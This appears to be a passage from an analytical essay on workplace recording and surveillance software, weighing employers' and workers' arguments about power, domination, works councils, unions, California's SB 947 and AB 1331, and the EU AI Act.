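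This is a good reason to let a worker start a recording when she feels threatened, or to record a disciplinary meeting if she asks for it. It is a much weaker reason to transcribe every conversation, because that would store a trainee's foolish questions along with a manager's insults. A camera doesn't necessarily restrain the person who controls it. One nanny said she had seen a colleague slapped after their employer saw on camera that the colleague was on the phone.

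People may also get used to recording. König expects monitored workers to return to their normal routines. Someone in her fortieth recorded meeting may well forget about the notetaker and speak freely. But she could quickly become cautious again if the company dismissed a colleague over an old transcript.

People who get used to being watched can also get better at hiding what they do. In the factory Bernstein studied, about 6% of the workers left every month, but those who stayed taught newcomers to perform the official method when managers or customers came past. Their phrase for keeping watch was borrowed from criminals looking out for the police.

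Employers can also rightly point out that recording can deter misconduct, such as slurs or gossip about a patient. But workers can't always tell what someone reviewing the recording later will object to. A sarcastic remark about a client may be cruel, or it may be a quick way to warn a colleague that the client never pays. An employer can reduce this doubt by saying exactly what it will look for and using the recordings for nothing else, provided that workers believe it.

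A fairly simple experiment could test how much useful speech is lost when meetings are recorded. Researchers could give project teams a plan with a hidden flaw and use software to transcribe the meetings of a randomly chosen half of the teams. They could then check each team's final written plan to see whether anyone had caught the flaw, so they wouldn't need to record the comparison group. If 60% of unrecorded teams and 45% of recorded teams caught it, a study with about 170 teams in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

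Researchers could repeat the test with new flaws after three and six months to see whether people get used to the recording. They could also keep some transcripts within the team and send others to managers, to find out whether people mind the recording itself or who can read it. To measure bullying, they would need an anonymous survey, because a fall in official complaints could mean either that managers behave better or that fewer people dare to complain.

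If recorded teams still missed more flaws after six months and reported just as much bullying, that would support the objection. If the difference disappeared by the third month and bullying fell, employers would have the better argument, at least for meetings.

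## Power between employer and employee, and collective limits on it

Even if recording made nobody speak less freely, a worker could still object that her employer alone decides what to record, what the recordings show about her and what happens next. Critics of monitoring often treat this objection and the one about privacy as the same, but the two can call for opposite remedies.

### Where power and privacy come apart

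Imagine a team of insurance agents who don't mind screen capture. They do nothing private on their work computers, and the firm deletes the images every night, after software has graded them. Any agent who averages below 70 for the month loses a $300 bonus. One agent scores 66 and asks why. Her supervisor tells her, truthfully, that he can see the number but can't explain or change it.

She has lost $300 through a judgement she can't question, even though the firm has learned nothing she wanted to hide. With more accurate software, fewer agents would lose money by mistake. But an agent who deserved her 66 would still have no way to find that out, and the firm could raise the threshold to 80 next month without asking anyone.

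An analysis of a California bill, the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), describes a software developer whose employer's system dismissed him because of an error in its data. The system locked him out of the office and his workstation without anyone stepping in, and he missed three weeks' work without pay before the company corrected the error. A second analysis of the same bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), mentions AI cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, so the drivers lost a bonus. More recording might have helped those drivers if someone had used it to check what the other cars did.

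If a consultancy recorded its directors' screens and meetings as fully as its receptionist's, the directors would lose as much privacy as she does, and perhaps more, since they say more that outsiders would like to hear. But a director could open the receptionist's recordings and dismiss her over them, and she couldn't do the same to him. If staff could open the directors' recordings too, and an elected committee could act on what it found, power in the firm would be more equal, but everyone would have less privacy.

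The consultancy can reply that directors who are also on camera have a good reason to limit the recording. That is true as long as they can't exempt themselves. The venture capital essay discussed earlier favours recording everything, but it expects companies to leave out meetings about legal and personnel matters, where managers decide what happens to staff.

### Domination, weak law and the price of labour

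Philosophers call the agent's position domination, which means being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. Philip Pettit, who did most to revive the idea, gives the example of a slave who may never be hit, because the master is kind, but who still depends on the master's mood. CBS News interviewed Olivia Stober, an artist with a retail job whose boss watched and listened to her through the store's cameras. The boss would text, email or phone the store if Stober greeted a customer the wrong way or failed to sign one up for the rewards programme, and had the same power over her on days without messages.

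In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that a firm is a kind of government, because some people in it give orders and punish those who disobey. She calls it private when the people who take the orders have no standing to hold it to account, which she thinks describes most American workplaces. American employers can generally dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including things the person did off duty, so recording employees gives them many more possible grounds for dismissal.

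Almost every boss has some discretion, so a critic can object that domination is everywhere at work and that we can't use the idea to decide how much is too much. It is more practical to ask whether the employer has to give reasons to somebody who can overrule it. A firm whose decisions go to an independent arbitrator has to, but the insurance firm doesn't.

In *Limitless Worker Surveillance* (2017), Ifeoma Ajunwa, Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz argued that American law set hardly any limits on what employers could collect, and that asking for workers' consent would not limit it either. They were especially worried about productivity apps and workplace wellness programmes, which can keep monitoring people at home. They proposed three possible laws: a general privacy statute along European lines, a narrower act on employees' privacy, and a still narrower one on their health data.

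Federal law forbids spying on union activity, and California has had rules against discrimination by automated systems at work since October 2025. But these rules cover particular abuses, and an employer is still free to take a screenshot every minute. Annette Bernhardt, who directs the technology and work programme at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, overstated the case slightly when she told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there are "literally no rules of the road" for monitoring and algorithmic management.

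Labour-process research, which studies how managers get work out of the time they have paid for, explains why an employer would want the recordings. An employer buys hours of labour, but the employment contract leaves open how much work is done in each hour. Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers settle this in their own favour by taking the planning of work away from the people who do it. On this view, recording helps managers speed up work, bargain from a stronger position and acquire know-how that used to belong to the workers.

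The evidence for a general speed-up is mixed. A policy brief from IELCC, a labour centre at the University of California, Riverside, reports more stress, more pressure to meet quotas and more fear of discipline among workers under AI surveillance, especially in logistics. But the meta-analyses discussed earlier found that monitoring did not raise performance on average, which counts against a general speed-up. The theory could still hold if the pressure comes from quotas that managers enforce with the data, because short laboratory tasks can hardly reproduce such quotas.

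Screen capture can also weaken an employee's bargaining position. Suppose a clerk earns $60,000 and would leave for $66,000, but hasn't started looking. An employer that doesn't know whether she is looking might offer her a $3,000 rise to keep her. If it can see from her screenshots that she never opens a job advertisement and often checks mortgage rates, it may offer nothing. She would then be $3,000 a year worse off, even though she broke no rule and the employer's inferences were correct. She has no similar view of the employer's budget.

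*When Bossware Manages Workers* (2025), by the American advocacy group the National Employment Law Project (NELP), lists deskilling, exploitative pay, the misclassification of employees as contractors and the suppression of collective bargaining among the software's harms. NELP therefore wants legislators to update ordinary labour law as well as regulate the software. Employers can misclassify and underpay people without any monitoring, so each harm needs its own evidence that the software makes it worse.

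### Replies from the employer's side

The power objection holds only if recording adds substantially to the employer's power, workers have no effective check on it, and they can't easily escape it by leaving.

The freedom to find another job, which is the usual reply to employees who dislike the software, protects them only partly because leaving costs money. Anderson answers that Mussolini was no less a dictator because Italians could emigrate, but this comparison overstates her case, since changing jobs is much easier than changing countries. A clerk who earns $5,000 a month, needs three months to find similar work and gets $1,800 a month in unemployment benefit loses $9,600 by leaving. Her employer can therefore impose any condition that she would pay less than $9,600 to avoid, and she will stay. If she does leave, the employer keeps her old recordings.

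In a response printed in Anderson's book, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that firms compete for workers and can do so by treating them well. He also points out that some restrictions on employees protect their colleagues. Competition does restrain employers where skills are scarce. But applicants can only avoid monitoring they know about, and in the British poll described earlier, even many managers did not know what their own organisation tracked. Cowen's argument therefore supports requiring employers to describe their monitoring in job advertisements.

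An employer can also rightly say that supervision is part of the bargain, since anyone who takes a job expects someone to check the work. The power objection doesn't deny this, but checking work rarely requires seeing the contents of everyone's screen. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a program that looks for AI agents that employees run on work computers without approval. It scans each computer once an hour without reading any content. If it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge instead of blocking the agent. The employer learns about a real security risk, and the employee learns that the employer knows. But she can only acknowledge the notice, so the second claim holds even for this considerate design.

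The best argument for recording employees is that it can protect them from a biased manager. If a manager rates an agent as rude because of her accent, recordings of her calls could prove him wrong and are better evidence than his memory. The business groups that opposed the California bill made a similar point, warning that it would hold back tools that "can help combat bias in decision making".

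This works only if the agent can access the calls. If only the manager can open the archive, he can pick out the one call in which she was short with a customer. The software can be biased too. The Assembly's labour committee cites a driver whom Uber Eats suspended because of ethnically biased facial recognition. The company had not told him how the process worked or given him an effective way to challenge it, and it later settled his claim. A right to see the recordings and to appeal to an independent person would still give honest employers nearly all the benefits claimed here, and would answer much of the objection about power.

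### Recordings that workers control

Workers can also use screen capture to monitor the company they work for. In 2020 the American delivery company Shipt changed how it calculated its shoppers' pay and did not publish the formula. Each shopper saw only her own pay, so no single shopper could have found a pattern across the group. Shoppers sent screenshots of their pay to an automated text service that Dan Calacci, then a researcher at MIT, had built with an organiser. The service read the figures from the images, and the pooled data suggested that about 40% of the shoppers who took part were earning less than before.

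Giving a worker control over recording doesn't protect everyone else. An employee who runs a notetaker all day to defend herself against her manager also records the colleague at the next desk. Employers also reasonably worry about confidential material. Canale and Soulis cite Samsung, which banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

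A free choice to share information can become compulsory without anyone ordering it. Suppose ten workers have private productivity scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and may show them to their manager. With no other information, the manager assumes that anyone who doesn't share has the average score, 55, so everyone above 55 gains by sharing. The five who haven't shared now average 30, so the workers with 40 and 50 share too. The remaining three average 20, so the worker with 30 shares, and then the worker with 20 does the same. The manager can then infer that the last worker's score is 10, even though she kept it private.

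People don't always follow this reasoning to its end, and some would refuse on principle to share their files. Still, giving each worker control of her own file is a weak protection if employers may ask to see it or draw conclusions from a refusal. The Shipt shoppers avoided this problem by pooling their data and publishing a finding about the group.

### Twenty-five workers in California

The People's Technology Coalition's *Bossware Comes to California*, published in October 2026, is the most recent account of monitoring from the workers' side. According to *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026), the report draws on the experiences of 25 California workers in healthcare, warehousing, software engineering, cleaning, sanitation, hotels and other industries. The report concludes that monitoring software is widespread across industries, especially software that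 collects biometric data such as faces, eye movements and voices. Some systems kept collecting data outside working hours.

Víctor Sánchez directs the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy, which belongs to the coalition. He told Lansing that some dismissed workers had nowhere to turn because nobody had made clear whom they could speak to. The insurance agent was in a similar position, but with a bonus at stake rather than a job. Sánchez found the secret tracking of emotions among the most frightening things in the report.

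The coalition, made up of eight labour councils and allied campaign groups, wants the regulation its report recommends. Workers who come to such a group, or whom it finds through unions, are more likely than others to have a grievance. Even a random sample of 25 workers would estimate a share near one half only to within about 20 percentage points either way, so the report can't establish that any practice is widespread. Interviews are much better at showing that a practice exists. If one worker in twenty experienced a particular kind of monitoring, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them 72% of the time.

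We can't tell from the interviews what employers intend, either. Sánchez believes these tools are meant to deskill people and move towards a "workerless future". If a worker said she no longer made the difficult decisions in her job after the software arrived, that would be good evidence of deskilling, but we would need her employer's own documents to show that it bought the software for this reason.

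The report calls for several protections, and few workers could negotiate any of them alone. It recommends that humans make decisions and workers be able to appeal them, that workers have the right to know about monitoring and to correct the data, and that intrusive and harmful uses be banned. It also recommends that all workers be protected and able to enforce these rights themselves.

### Works councils and unions

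Anderson names four things that restrain a government: the freedom to leave it, laws that bind it, rights it may not override, and a say in what it does. Collective limits on monitoring supply the last three in very different amounts:

| Limit | What workers get | Can it stop the recording? |
|---|---|---|
| German works council | A vote on the system before it starts | Yes, unless a conciliation committee overrules it |
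| French staff committee | An opinion on the system before it starts | Only until the consultation ends |
| American union | Negotiations | If the union wins this in the contract |
| California's SB 947 | A human check on automated discipline | No |
| California's AB 1331 | A ban in bathrooms | Only there |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Notice, human oversight and an explanation | No |

In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives the works council a say over any technical device "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads this as covering any device capable of such monitoring, so an employer can't bypass the council by calling its screen capture a security tool. If the two sides can't agree, a committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The council therefore can't veto the monitoring outright, but the employer has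 to bargain with it over how often screens are captured, how long the images are kept and who may see them.

The right has limited coverage because employees have to elect a works council, and fewer than half of those in the German private sector have one. It also depends on the employer's access to the data. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court found that a company could let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts without the works council's agreement, since the employer could not see what they did there. By the same reasoning, a company might not need the council's agreement to let an employee run a notetaking app on a private account, even though the app records everyone in the room.

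The German survey described earlier found no measurable protection against stress where works councils were influential. But a council that persuaded the employer to stop taking webcam photographs would still spare its members the stress of being photographed, even if the remaining monitoring stayed just as stressful.

French law gives workers earlier warning but less control. A company with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its elected social and economic committee before it introduces any means of monitoring staff. The committee can call in an expert, mostly at the company's expense, before giving its opinion. The company must complete this procedure but can ignore the opinion. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's new AI tools, already in a pilot phase, until the consultation was over. Such a delay gives staff time to organise and makes managers answer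 difficult questions about the system.

American unions have to win limits on monitoring through negotiation. In a 1997 case involving Colgate-Palmolive, the National Labor Relations Board decided that an employer must bargain with the union before installing hidden cameras. The employer must negotiate in good faith, but may usually go ahead if the talks reach a genuine deadlock. When the brewer Anheuser-Busch installed hidden cameras without bargaining, the Board found that it had broken the law, but would not undo the discipline of workers whom the cameras had caught in misconduct.

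A strong union can get more than the law requires. The Teamsters' 2023 contract with the delivery company UPS limits cameras that face the driver. But only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. Others can still act together. Meta's staff signed a petition, and the company later added a pause button. But a company can withdraw such a concession whenever it likes, whereas a union contract binds it until the contract expires.

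### California's laws on discipline and bathrooms

California has tried to give some protection to workers without a union. The state's law on automated discipline, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies from 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use the result if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the software, and provide a human contact. In a lawsuit or an official proceeding, once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or that the system was not the main basis for its decision.

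The June 2026 version that the Assembly's labour committee analysed was considerably stronger:

| | June 2026 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Human check | An independent investigation | Corroboration, which may use the same data as the software |
| What the worker can get | A copy of up to 12 months of her data | A "meaningful, objective description" of it |
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
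| Predicting behaviour | Banned as a basis for decisions about work | Banned if the employer predicts and punishes the use of legal rights |
| Lawsuits by workers | Allowed | Not allowed |

The change to the human check matters most for recordings. Suppose software uses webcam photographs to flag a clerk as idle. The law seems to let a reviewer confirm the flag using the same photographs, which can easily mislead the reviewer too. A more careful reviewer would count the invoices the clerk finished that day. Under the law, a reviewer may consult such work product but doesn't have to.

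The narrower rule on prediction leaves another gap. The privacy committee describes a product with a "Union Vulnerability Index", which uses surveys and personnel data to flag groups or sites where staff may organise. An employer would break the new law by punishing a worker for organising after such a forecast, but probably not by using the index to decide where to hold anti-union meetings.

Workers can't sue under the No Robo Bosses Act themselves. They depend on the labor commissioner, the attorney general or local prosecutors to enforce it, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). The penalty is $500 for each violation, much less than the $2,400 that a full-time worker earning $20 an hour would lose in three weeks without pay. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written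 for employers, lists reinstatement among the commissioner's other remedies. A union contract can waive the whole law if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management, so a union can exchange the law's protections for better ones.

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill covered low-risk tools and firms of every size, and that any mistake would lead to costly litigation. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 partly because it required notices about "even the most innocuous tools". The litigation argument became much weaker once workers could no longer sue. The complaint about small firms is fairer, since a ten-person company may have nobody to act as a trained reviewer. But a company that size has few dismissals to review, and its owner would probably want to see the evidence anyway.

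AB 1331, the bathroom law, was narrowed even more. Its 2025 version would also have restricted monitoring in break rooms and cafeterias. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1331 (Elhawary) Workplace Surveillance* (2025) opposed this because Chamber members had dealt with thefts, drug sales, stalking and fights there, and an employer might need to watch live footage after someone pressed a panic button. It added that the state's safety regulator was drafting rules that encouraged the use of cameras to address workplace violence. These are good reasons for video that someone checks after an incident but weaker reasons for recording conversations over lunch, though the Chamber also wanted audio analysis to find suspicious people faster. The bill stalled that year, and SHRM, an association of personnel managers, credited its own lobbying.

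According to GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), the version of the bill that passed bars employers from monitoring employees in workplace bathrooms without a court order and usually lets employees leave tracking devices outside. California already banned audio and video recording in workplace toilets, so the law mainly extends the ban to other devices, such as location trackers. It still lets an employer check a device for "one-time entry and exit", which seems to allow a record of how long someone was inside. The law may therefore not do much to help a worker who fears having to explain a six-minute visit.

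Neither law restricts screen capture, webcam photographs or audio recording at a desk. AB 1883, signed the same day, bans inferring emotions, which is only one use of these methods.

### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the whole system. It treats AI as high-risk if an employer uses it to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, or to decide on promotion and dismissal. The developer must manage the risks, test the system's accuracy and design it so that a person can oversee it. The employer must assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. A worker dismissed partly on the basis of such a system's output can ask for a clear explanation of its role in the decision.

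These duties would at least have helped the insurance agent learn why she scored 66. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. They don't cover recording without AI, and they give workers' representatives information but no vote. The Act allows member states to keep laws that protect workers better, so German works councils keep their existing rights.

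People who find work through online platforms already have stronger rights on paper. A 2024 EU directive bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional states or private conversations, collecting data while they aren't working, or using data to predict whether they will organise. Workers can demand a written explanation of an important automated decision and ask a human to review it. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

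In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose similar rules for all workers, requiring a human to make any decision about hiring, dismissal or pay. The Commission had planned to propose a Quality Jobs Act by the end of 2026, and its consultation with employers and unions covered algorithmic management. Only the Commission can propose such a law, and member states would then need time to apply it, so office workers could wait years for protections that delivery riders should already have.
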